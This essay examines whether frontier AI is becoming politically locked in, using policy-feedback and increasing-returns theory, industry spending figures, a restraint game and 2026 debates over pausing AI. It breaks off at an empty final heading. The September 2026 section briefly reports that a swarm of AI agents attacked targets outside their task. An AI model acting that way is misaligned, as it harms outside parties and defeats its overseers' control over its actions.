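# Policy feedback, increasing returns and the political lock-in of the AI industry

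## How policies and investments create their own defenders

Policy feedback is the effect that a policy, once adopted, has on its own later politics. A government that sets up a pension, a farm subsidy or a licensing scheme also changes who has money, who has reason to organize and how people plan their lives. Those changes affect every later attempt to alter the scheme. Political scientists developed the idea mainly by studying the history of the welfare state. Economists have described a similar process in technologies and industries, where the changes come from private investment rather than a law.

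Some recent writing applies this reasoning to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training and deploying them. The claim is that the longer frontier AI grows unrestricted, the more groups defend it and the harder it becomes to impose a limit, meaning any binding restriction on it, from compulsory audits to a ban. These groups are constituencies, which gain from a policy or an industry and can act politically to defend it. People who like a product but would not vote, donate or organize over it are not yet a constituency.

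Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers and a new interest group. Ideally, a government would impose the right rules before the industry had any political strength. But nobody yet knows the right rules for AI, and because people learn about a technology's harms mostly by using it, policymakers can't learn what the rules should be without letting the industry grow. As it grows, the industry gains influence over elected officials through the votes of its employees and suppliers, its money, public sympathy, and its presence in the places where votes count most. By the time policymakers know the right rules, the industry may be strong enough to block those rules.

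The argument is weakest in the step from market power to political power. Callander says that the conversion is not one-to-one, so an industry could be rich but politically weak if it has few employees and a poor reputation. He measures none of this for AI. His one example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. That shows how fast an industry can turn market value into donations, but not how long the resulting influence lasts.

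### A pension that became hard to leave

Social Security, the public pension that the United States enacted in 1935, shows the mechanism over a longer period. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) uses the mechanism to help explain why Ronald Reagan failed to restructure public pensions in the 1980s while Margaret Thatcher succeeded. Since 1939 the American scheme has been pay-as-you-go, meaning that current workers' contributions pay for current retirees. Suppose each generation owes 100 units to its parents' retirement and expects the same from its children. To switch to private savings, one generation would have to pay the 100 it owes and save another 100 for itself. Pierson calls this the double-payment problem. The extra payment would have been small in the early years, when few people had retired in reliance on the scheme, but it grew as more people reached old age having planned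 around a public pension.

Britain had no such bill, or a much smaller one. Conservative and Labour governments alternated through the 1960s and 1970s, and no earnings-related scheme had time to mature, so Thatcher could shift retirement provision a long way toward the private sector. The comparison is better evidence than the American case alone, because it includes a country where the pension had not locked in. But the two countries differ in more than their pensions, since a British prime minister with a parliamentary majority also faces far fewer veto points, the stages at which one actor can block a change.

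Older Americans also acquired an unusually strong lobby, the American Association of Retired Persons (AARP). Its growth owed much to inadequate public health benefits for the elderly. The AARP sold its members insurance to fill the gap, and after Medicare (public health insurance for the elderly) began, it sold policies to cover what Medicare left out. This gave people a private reason to join, and the AARP gained members it could speak for in Washington.

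Reformers who want to replace a pay-as-you-go pension with individual savings accounts face two separate obstacles. Workers would have to pay for current retirees while saving for their own retirement, and retirees may lobby to keep the existing program. The double payment would be a burden even if no retirees organized, and a lobby can defend a program that would cost little to end. An AI industry might present either obstacle without the other.

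### From the tariff to the welfare state

E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, wrote in a 1935 book on the tariff that "new policies create a new politics". For decades afterward, political scientists mostly treated policy as a result of politics, and seldom as a cause of it. This approach became harder to defend as government grew. By the early 1990s, as Pierson noted, between 30 and 60 percent of national income in the rich democracies passed through government programs.

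Theda Skocpol's *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992) applied the idea to a period before big government. After the American Civil War, Congress granted pensions to Union veterans and then made them more generous. The veterans organized to demand further improvements, and their main association, the Grand Army of the Republic, set up a committee in Washington to lobby for them. The Bureau of Pensions became one of the largest federal agencies, with its own interest in the program. But the pensions also became tied to party patronage, which in Skocpol's account weakened support for them and for a broader old-age pension before the New Deal.

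So one program produced feedback in both directions. Self-reinforcing feedback strengthens support for a policy or makes it costlier to leave. Self-undermining feedback weakens support, because the policy's costs create opponents or because better alternatives appear. (Some authors write "positive" and "negative" feedback, but two schools of political science attach those words to opposite effects, so the longer terms are safer.)

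Pierson's 1993 article, a review of four books including Skocpol's, sorted the scattered findings into effects that work through resources and incentives and effects that work through how people interpret the world. He wrote that persuasive examples were easy to find, but nobody could say how common the effects were or when to expect them. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Jacobs and Mettler's later study of public opinion on the 2010 American health insurance reform, also stresses that feedback does not always occur and that its form varies considerably, so an analogy with the pension case cannot settle anything about AI.

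Restrictions also produce feedback, some of which strengthens their opponents. Pierson cites David Vogel's history of American business, which describes how the regulatory laws of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once. Executives who had lobbied for their own sector discovered a common interest and founded or revived bodies such as the Business Roundtable and the United States Chamber of Commerce. A broad limit on AI could unite firms in the same way.

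### Two meanings of path dependence

Path dependence has a loose meaning and a strict one, and switching between them causes much confusion. In the loose sense, earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates this sense with a definition by the historian William Sewell. It is close to "history matters" and does not imply that a path is hard to leave. Past events may even provoke a reaction in the opposite direction.

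In the strict sense, which comes from the political scientist Margaret Levi, path dependence means that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high". She prefers the image of a tree. A climber can move from one branch to another, and must if her branch dies, but she tends to follow the branch on which she began. Pierson adopts this strict sense and ties it to increasing returns, a process in which each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive than the alternatives.

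A standard model uses an urn with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color, then repeats. If the urn holds *r* red balls and *b* black ones, the chance that the next draw is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*). It starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one red draw and to 3/4 after two. The first added ball moves the red share by about 17 percentage points. With 1,000 balls in the urn, half of them red, one more red ball moves it by about 0.05 points. Early draws therefore affect the final share far more than late ones, and nobody can tell at the start where it will settle. The economist W. Brian Arthur traced such processes in technology to large fixed costs, learning, coordination and self-fulfilling expectations.

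The claim about AI depends on the strict sense, so it requires evidence that the *same* limit would be harder to adopt in two years than it is now. Past choices shaped today's AI industry, but that does not show that a limit is getting harder to adopt. The industry's size does not show this either, unless it also makes changing course harder.

Pierson argues that politics is more prone to lock-in than markets are. Politicians face voters every few years, but the drawbacks of changing course come early and the benefits come late, often under a successor. When an adviser urged David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term finances, Stockman saw little point in spending political capital on another person's problem in 2010. Political institutions also tend to favor the status quo by design.

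Lock-in is the condition in which changing course requires more than the supporters of change can muster. It can weaken because the path becomes easier to leave. It can also weaken because the path's opponents grow stronger, even if leaving is as hard as ever. Pierson states that nothing freezes permanently and that change continues within bounds until something erodes or overwhelms whatever was holding the path in place. He also observed in 1993 that lock-in tends to remove an issue from politics, since people stop fighting over options they no longer think possible. An open political fight over limiting AI would therefore be evidence that lock-in is incomplete.

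### Four things that could be locked in

"AI is locked in" can refer to at least four different things.

The broadest dependence is on AI in general, in offices, hospitals, software and homes. If firms reorganize their work around AI systems, withdrawing those systems becomes expensive, whoever supplies them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates societal dependence on AI and public support for it as difficult to reverse.

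Lock-in can also apply more narrowly, to the present technical approach. Callander argues that the first firms in the market are also the first in politics, where they can lobby for standards that suit their own methods. Later entrants then have a reason to copy those methods and leave others unexplored. This could happen even if the industry's general power over government did not grow, and a country could be stuck with a poor technique even while regulating it heavily.

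Callander and Barnett disagree about the political power of the leading AI firms. Callander fears that the industry will become politically stronger than the policymaker. Barnett rates AI company influence as reversible, though he expects it to worsen both societal dependence and states' reluctance to accept international verification. Both views are judgments made without measurement. They are also closer than they look, since Callander proposes remedies, such as a dedicated agency or rules that keep money, jobs and public sympathy from accumulating in the same firms.

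The last object of lock-in is the continued scaling of frontier models, in which developers train each generation with more computing power than the one before. Most proposals for strong limits target scaling, which can continue or stop independently of the other three objects. If a leading firm collapsed, a rival could continue scaling, and the training of larger models could stop even if AI use were irreversible in practice. A cap on training might even suit the leading firms, because newcomers could not then overtake them by training larger models.

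Political lock-in is only one of the things that could prevent a limit on AI. The five pathways that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse are all technical, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. Once people around the world had copied such a model, nobody could recall it, even if public opinion changed.

### A ladder of limits

How hard a limit is to adopt depends on which limit it is. Ordered roughly by how much they would stop, the main candidates are:

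1. Disclosure and audits. Developers must report on their models and let outsiders check them, but may go on building.
2. Licensing or emergency powers. Developers need permission to train or release a frontier model, or the government can order a halt when it sees a danger.
3. A cap on training. The law forbids training runs above a set amount of computing power, and existing models stay in use.
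4. An international pause. Several states stop frontier training together and verify one another's compliance.
5. A rollback. Governments withdraw systems that people and firms already use.

Barnett's own plan combines the third and fourth rungs. States would forbid training above a compute threshold, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track the production of new chips, restrict research that would defeat the threshold, and open all of this to international verification. Running existing models would remain legal, on the premise that they are not catastrophically dangerous. The plan can restrict training while allowing use because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, while only a few can run the finished model. If states came to distrust the monitoring, they might have to power their chips down and let inspectors from rival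 countries check that they are off. That would also end the economic benefits of using existing models and push the plan toward the fifth rung.

Each policy on the ladder meets different opponents. Audits mostly burden developers. A training cap would also hurt investors and suppliers who have paid for the next generation of models, and a rollback would affect everyone who relies on the current one. If AI use is what becomes entrenched, a rollback should become impossible long before a cap does. But the ladder only roughly ranks policies by difficulty. Barnett argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so sustained restraint of almost any kind requires international verification. On that view, a national cap without a treaty may be easier to pass than an international pause but harder to keep.

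### Limits can entrench themselves as well

The theory applies to regulation as well as to industry. An audit law creates work for auditors and inspectors, and firms that have spent money on compliance do not want that money wasted. The law can also build skills the state would otherwise lack. Pierson draws on John Ikenberry's study of American energy policy, which found that earlier policies had hindered the growth of expertise and operating experience, so the federal government had little of either when the oil crisis came in the 1970s. A modest AI rule adopted early could leave a government better able to enforce a stronger one later.

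Entrenchment is often deliberate. Terry Moe, another political scientist Pierson relies on, pointed out that officials who expect to lose power design agencies their successors cannot easily control, even if that means giving up control themselves. Supporters of a limit on AI would have the same motive to protect it from later officials.

A policy can survive this way even if it isn't a good one. American housing and transport policies after the Second World War encouraged suburbs to spread, which later limited the options in areas as distant as energy and school desegregation. A cap on the computing power used to train AI models could prove too loose or too strict. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In two years, a model that just reaches the legal threshold today would need 1/9 of the computing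 power at the low end of that range and 1/3,600 at the high end. If there were not enough votes to lower the threshold, it would soon permit what it was meant to forbid. A threshold set too low could block useful and harmless systems for years, because the agency that enforces it and the established firms it shields from competition would defend it.

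## Fixed costs, learning and coordination in the AI buildout

Under increasing returns, an intervention that could redirect a process early on has little effect later. A Polya urn, in which each ball drawn is returned with another of the same color, illustrates the difference. If the urn holds 4 red balls and 1 black, the next draw has a 20 percent chance of being black. If someone adds three black balls, that chance rises to 4/8, or 50 percent. Once the urn has filled to 400 red and 100 black, adding three black balls raises the chance from 20 percent to only 103/503, or about 20.5 percent. Raising it to 50 percent would then take 300 black balls.

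An early push has more influence than a later one, but it doesn't settle the outcome, and whoever makes it knows less about where the process will end up. If the process starts with four balls of each color, the black share ends at 50 percent on average, but a typical run finishes about 17 percentage points above or below that. If it starts with 103 black balls and 400 red, the typical deviation from the average is under 2 points.

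Pierson notes that the urn can settle at any mix of colors, while many social processes probably have only two likely outcomes, such as the adoption of one technical standard or its rival.

### Four conditions in technology and four features of politics

W. Brian Arthur named four conditions under which a technology tends to have increasing returns:

- Large fixed costs. A firm that must spend heavily before it sells anything can spread that cost over more output as it grows, so it has a reason to pick one option and stay with it.
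- Learning effects. People get better at using and improving a complex system as they work with it.
- Coordination effects. Each user gains more as others choose the same option, often because it depends on linked infrastructure, as cars depend on roads and fuel stations.
- Adaptive expectations. People back the option they expect to win, which helps it win.

Fixed costs, learning and coordination depend on things that already exist, such as equipment, skills and contracts, so they are easier to check in the AI industry than expectations are.

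Pierson names four features of politics that make increasing returns common there, in addition to politicians' short time horizons and the status quo bias of political institutions. One is that politics depends on collective action. A law benefits people who did nothing to pass it, so most people have a reason to leave the campaigning to others, and starting an organization is hard. Organizations that do get established tend to last. Theda Skocpol studied American associations that had ever enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades. She counted only groups that had grown this large, so her figures don't show how many failed earlier.

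Politics is also dense with institutions, and people can't opt out of a law they dislike the way they can leave a bad boss. They therefore acquire skills, relationships and even identities that fit the existing rules, and changing the rules would make some of these less useful.

Those who hold political authority can also rewrite the rules in their favor, so a small advantage may widen over time. Pierson treats this as a separate source of path dependence that is not on Arthur's list.

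The last feature is opacity. Politics has no equivalent of the prices and sales figures that help firms spot a bad product. Voters act only occasionally, a policy's effects may take years to appear, and it is often unclear which part of a policy failed. In these conditions, people tend to accept information that fits their existing beliefs and filter out the rest, so mistakes can persist.

These arguments are general, but they suggest that if the AI industry builds up an advantage, politics will be slow to correct it. Three of Arthur's conditions help to answer the separate question of whether the industry is building one.

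### Fixed costs: how much of the spending binds anyone

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined plans for the full year at $720–740 billion and thinks they will likely spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. By his count, the four companies have spent over $2 trillion on capital investment in their whole history, roughly a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Some of this spending is not for AI. About $28 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter went to businesses other than its cloud division.

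Alphabet has also promised to pay for much that it hasn't yet received. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, cites the company's quarterly filing, which lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for chips, servers and electricity, as well as video rights, and $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not started. Alphabet had also given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Chang (2026), in *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*, put purchase commitments and other contractual obligations at $811 billion at the end of June. If that figure counts the same things as the $924.4 billion, the total grew by about $113 billion in three months. Pulling out would probably cost Alphabet less than the full amount, since suppliers might accept a fee or sell the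 goods to someone else.

Arthur's condition concerns fixed costs, which a firm pays however many customers it has. Training a model is one such cost. If training costs $500 million, that comes to $100 per customer with 5 million customers and $10 with 50 million. *Neural Network Effects*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking analysis of the market as of October 2024, put training costs for frontier models at hundreds of millions of dollars and rising, and called the cost of running a finished model relatively low.

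Servers that answer customers' queries don't fit the condition as well, because more customers need more servers. Running a model can also be expensive. Meta told investors in October 2026 that its Muse model was still very compute-intensive to run, and that it was counting on a more than tenfold gain in cost efficiency over the next year to make the model profitable. Fitzgerald's totals don't separate training from serving, so it is unclear from them how much of the spending is a fixed cost in Arthur's sense.

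Path dependence in the strict sense requires the cost of changing course to rise over time. Alphabet says that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in one quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went to data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. If a firm buys $100 million of servers every year and writes them off evenly over six years, then from the sixth year on its servers have a remaining value of $350 million just after each purchase. After that, its stake grows only if its annual purchases grow. The big four's purchases are growing very fast, so for now a limit that idled their servers would get costlier every year. If spending leveled off, the stake in servers would stop growing about six years later, though the stake in buildings could keep rising for longer.

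Past spending does less to commit a firm to building the next, larger model. INET found that developers increased the computing power used for frontier models by a factor of 4.1 a year over 15 years. At that rate, the computing power behind this year's model would cover less than a quarter of what next year's model needs. Most of the cost of the next model has yet to be incurred, so a developer can stop scaling without writing off much of what it has already built. Signed contracts for future chips and power commit it to scaling more than finished buildings do.

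The spending also makes these companies depend on investors who could refuse to fund more of it. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell 70 percent in a year to $62 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13 percent after its October results, although slower growth in its search business also worried investors. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Bondholders have reason to oppose legal limits that would endanger repayment, but they could also limit the spending themselves by declining to lend for the next round.

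### Learning effects: who keeps the know-how

Developers get better at building and running models with practice. INET reports that OpenAI cut the cost of generating output by 92 percent between March 2023, when it released GPT-4, and October 2024, while responses improved and became more than three times as fast. Better chips probably account for part of these gains.

INET also describes two loops that could widen a lead. A better model attracts more users, whose data help improve it further. And a firm can use its best model to speed up research on the next one, which might let a leading laboratory pull far ahead of its rivals. The research loop matters more for the politics of a limit. If each model makes its successor cheaper to develop, stopping means giving up more with every generation, as increasing returns require. INET does not measure the size of the effect.

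Learning entrenches a particular firm only if that firm can keep what it learns to itself. By October 2024, according to INET, at least 14 companies had produced models that beat the original GPT-4 on popular benchmarks, so evidently much of the know-how had spread or others had worked it out for themselves. When know-how spreads, individual firms become less entrenched, but a shared technique can become more so because engineers at many firms become expert in the same kind of model.

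Engineers also learn when they face restrictions. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that American economic controls forced the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find a more efficient approach, which surprised the large American developers. A cap on training would presumably speed up the efficiency gains that already weaken any compute threshold, making the cap easier for firms to tolerate.

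Customers learn too, which makes withdrawing AI more disruptive but has little effect on how disruptive a cap on its growth would be. A lawyer who has become good at directing and checking an AI system's drafts could keep using that skill if no larger model ever appeared, but a rollback would make it worthless.

### Coordination effects: tied to a vendor or tied to AI

AI models depend much less than telephones do on network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. INET judges these effects less pronounced for AI models than for social media. Coordination matters more among the products that surround a model, such as chips, software tools and cloud services, which work best when they are compatible.

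Corrigan reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the world market for cloud computing, and that the vast majority of commercial AI developers rely on at least one of them. Developers tend to use the software tools of whichever cloud they rent, because they are at hand and easy to integrate. A developer that later wants to switch providers may have to replace the tools as well as the servers.

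Still, some ties have loosened. In January 2023 OpenAI agreed to make Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in exchange for an investment of $10 billion in cash and computing credits. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would offer its newest model through Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's. Google now sells the processors it designed for its own use, and Alphabet cited those sales as one reason for the growth of its cloud business, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*.

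Firms that use AI models also face switching costs. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) note that a company that adopts a model builds workflows, prompt libraries and connected software around it, and trains it further on its own data. They model mathematically how these ties weaken a customer's leverage over its vendor. If proof of harm would let a customer with no switching costs recover a share *δ* of its loss, a customer with switching cost *s* can recover only *δ*/(1 + *s*), which is half as much at *s* = 1 and a tenth as much at *s* = 9.

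A customer with so little to gain from finding a fault spends less on looking for one, and the vendor, less afraid of exposure, does less to prevent harm. In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, lowering *s* from 9 to 1 cuts the probability of harm from 37 to 27 percent. They chose these values for illustration and have no data on how often customers switch. But the mechanism could also affect regulation, because customers who stop looking for faults produce less evidence that a regulator might act on.

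Low prices in a young market do not show whether customers are tied to one vendor or can move. INET found competition so fierce in 2024 that prices were close to the cost of serving each customer, which suggests that customers could move. But Burnat and Davidson cite older economic work on a pattern called "invest then harvest", in which firms charge little while winning customers and raise prices once those customers are stuck. Better evidence would be the number of customers who leave each vendor in a year, or a comparison of what long-standing and new customers pay.

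A customer that can change AI vendors can still depend on AI itself. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, suggests that a technology has become infrastructure when others organize their practices around it and cannot replace it without serious disruption. Herrera offers this as a definition and doesn't measure how many organizations meet it. Rules that make switching easier would weaken individual vendors, but they could also deepen dependence on AI as a whole by speeding up adoption, because a company risks less by building on AI if it can change suppliers later.

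### Sunk costs, and what a cap would leave intact

The $2 trillion these four companies have already spent does not by itself commit them to carry on. Pierson warns against calling such spending "sunk costs", because economists use that term for money that can't be recovered and should therefore not influence today's choices. His argument is about earlier choices that still matter because the adaptations people made to them continue to bring benefits. An alternative might be better in theory and still not be worth a switch if matching those benefits would take a large new investment.

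Suppose a firm has just paid $10 billion for a data center whose servers will last six years. Three-quarters of the chips serve existing models and earn $3 billion a year after running costs. The rest will spend two years training a larger model, at a running cost of $0.5 billion a year. The firm expects the new model to add $2.5 billion a year for the remaining four years. (These numbers are invented and exclude interest.) With no limit in place, the firm expects $18 billion from existing models and $10 billion from the new one, less $1 billion for training, or $27 billion in all.

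(a) The government caps new frontier training. The firm keeps the $18 billion from its existing models. If the training chips stand idle, it loses $9 billion, a third of what it expected. If it used them to serve customers instead, at the same rate of earnings, they would bring in $1 billion a year, raising the total to $24 billion and cutting the loss to $3 billion. This depends on customers wanting the extra capacity, and in October 2026 Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply.

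(b) The government bans deployment. The firm loses the $18 billion, and also the $10 billion, since it cannot sell the new model either. It keeps only what the building and chips can earn in other work.

Neither calculation includes the $10 billion purchase price, because that money is gone under any policy. The firm has reason to fight for the income that a policy would take away. On these numbers, a ban would take away between three and nine times as much income as a cap if the chips have no other use.

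The result depends heavily on the split between serving and training. A firm that built its data center mainly for training would lose much more under a cap, and so would a chip maker whose orders depend on models continuing to grow. The example also assumes that income from existing models stays steady. If the cap applied in only one country, foreign rivals could train better models and take the firm's customers. Existing models would probably keep their value longer than they do now under a worldwide cap, because much larger ones would not replace them.

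### How strongly each condition applies

The three conditions have different effects on the four things that could be locked in. The ratings below are rough judgments, since almost nobody has measured these effects for AI. The ratings for political power are the least certain, because they concern only the firms' market position.

| What could be locked in | Fixed costs | Learning effects | Coordination effects |
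|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in general | Moderate: servers already in place make continued use cheap | Moderate: users' skills carry over from one model to another | Moderate: firms build workflows and software around AI |
| The present technical approach | Moderate: new buildings last for decades, but servers for about six years | Strong: engineers at many firms specialize in the same kind of model | Moderate: chips, tools and cloud services fit together, but alternatives exist |
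| The political power of leading firms | Moderate: the expense keeps out newcomers, but the firms need outside money | Weak: rivals have caught up quickly | Weak to moderate: a few cloud firms dominate, but customers may be able to move |
| Continued scaling | Moderate while spending grows, weak if it levels off | Uncertain: potentially strong if AI speeds up AI research | Weak: customers don't need larger models in order to work with one another |

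The lock-in of AI scaling depends almost entirely on learning, because customers can keep their workflows without larger models and developers have not yet paid for most of the computing power those models would need. If AI systems make each new generation much cheaper to develop, a cap on scaling will become harder to adopt with every year of delay. Otherwise, the main obstacles will be contracts for future equipment and the income that firms and investors expect from models that don't yet exist.

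## Expectations that AI growth is inevitable

The income that AI firms expect from future models depends partly on what they think their rivals will do. Such forecasts can become self-fulfilling through adaptive expectations, the last of Arthur's four conditions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the sociologist Robert Merton's classic example, a bank run. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail.

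A cloud company that expects its rivals to buy more AI chips may order more itself, which gives the rivals a reason to do the same. Investors put money into the firms they expect to lead, and the money helps those firms lead. A government that expects a foreign rival to keep developing AI may decline to restrict its own developers, and the rival then sees no restraint to match. Legislators who think a limit cannot pass will not draft one, so the limit has no sponsors and looks as unlikely to pass as they expected.

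### A game with two stable outcomes

Suppose two developers or two states, A and B, must each decide whether to build the next generation of models or hold back. The numbers are invented, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B builds | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −2, −2 | 3, −10 |
| A holds | −10, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both players hold, each gets 4, and a player that built alone would get 3. If both build, each gets −2, and a player that held alone would get −10. Either outcome therefore persists once reached, because neither player gains by switching alone, although both prefer the outcome in which they both hold.

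Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B building. A expects −2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 5*p* from building and −10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 14*p* from holding, so building is better when *p* is above 1/9. Even if A is 80 percent sure that B will hold, it builds, because it expects 2 from building and 1.2 from holding. If B suspects that A has such doubts, B has reason to build too.

More players make this worse. Suppose A has five rivals, each of which independently has a 97 percent chance of holding, and a single builder would inflict the loss of 10. The chance that at least one rival builds is about 14 percent, which is over the threshold.

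Verification can lower *p* by showing A that B is holding. It also makes cheating less rewarding. Suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a secret builder early enough for the other side to catch up, so that both end with −2. A lone builder then expects 3 − 5*q* and its victim expects −10 + 8*q*. Building is the better choice only if *p* exceeds (1 + 5*q*)/(9 − 3*q*). Even imperfect inspection makes restraint much safer, because this threshold rises from 11 percent without inspectors to 47 percent if they catch half of all cheats and 87 percent if they catch nine in ten.

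All of this assumes that a lone builder gets less than it would from mutual restraint. If building alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each player would do better to build whatever the other did, and a forecast of restraint would only encourage building. Verification could still help, because a lone builder would expect 5 − 7*q*, which falls below the 4 it would get from mutual restraint once inspectors catch more than one cheat in seven.

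Someone who calls AI growth inevitable may mean that they expect others to build AI, an expectation that better information could change, or simply that they prefer to win.

### Executives and their rivals

On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because the company could put spare infrastructure to other uses. His argument rests on unequal losses, like the −10 and −2 in the game. Pichai could believe it without thinking AI growth is inevitable, since even a modest chance of missing something very large would make underinvesting the greater risk.

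Anthropic, the developer of Claude, once held back a model on its own. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that in the summer of 2022 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided not to release the first Claude, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told TIME that he suspected it was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

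Anthropic later adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures. It hoped competitors would follow, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. The policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

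In the terms of the game, Anthropic went from promising to hold regardless of what others did to promising to hold only when a rival that built could not hurt it much. This is the clearest case of a company changing its written rules because of a forecast about its competitors. It doesn't show that the competitors then built any faster, and a company that wanted to continue for other reasons could have given the same explanation.

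### Inevitability in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for such arguments in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped their statements into themes. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses frequently invoked and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies that build it serve the country's values and interests.

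William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to treat slowing AI as infeasible.

The study is good evidence that these ideas came up at the hearings, but weaker evidence that industry introduced them. Senator Cory Booker also used the image of the genie, two hearings before Dally. Leach gives representative examples without counting how often each theme appeared, and she set out to find framings that industry dominates. She writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, yet her appendix lists all 21 witnesses and places only eight of them solely in the technology industry. At least two witnesses, the computer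 scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen, which is also a narrower view than believing that nothing can restrain AI. He said this in a series of hearings about what rules to write, and someone who thinks a pause is hopeless can still vote for audits or licensing.

Competition with China made the argument more specific. Dally asked the senators to weigh national security and abuse of the technology against preserving America's lead. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, worried that Chinese AI would strengthen the values of the Chinese Communist Party. This is a better argument than saying that the genie is out of the bottle, because it identifies who would build AI if the United States stopped and what Americans might lose. But it is only an argument against the United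 States stopping alone. If inspectors could check that China had stopped too, the fear of coming second would be a reason to sign an agreement.

### Did the expectation reverse in 2026?

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei still described the arrival of very powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). By June his company had called for an option to pause. A few days later OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary, though the same post also listed an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's goals (The Decoder, *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*).

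In July more than a thousand employees (1,178, according to Inc. Russia) of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support international work on mechanisms for slowing frontier AI if needed, but didn't ask any company to stop alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticized the 2023 pause letter for missing most of the technical nuance. He now said that slowing down might be necessary, and that the main difficulty had been finding a way to do it without shutting out competitors or appearing to collude.

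In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets outside their task. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had "made little sense", since researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He proposed placing external evaluators in each company, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

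He did not expect the last step to go far. According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, he considered a broad slowdown or pause unlikely in the near future, because compliance is hard to verify and one side might defect. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he opposed any slowdown that would let China overtake and supported restrictions on selling it advanced chips.

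Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. The governments were less receptive, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Later in September, a few days after his government agreed to hold AI talks with China, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

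Taken literally, Trump's reply means he prefers to win, so a promise of Chinese restraint would not change his mind. The Global Times objected instead that Amodei, by combining an offer of restraint with chip controls, gave the Chinese government grounds to doubt that the United States meant to hold back at all.

### Pauses at OpenAI

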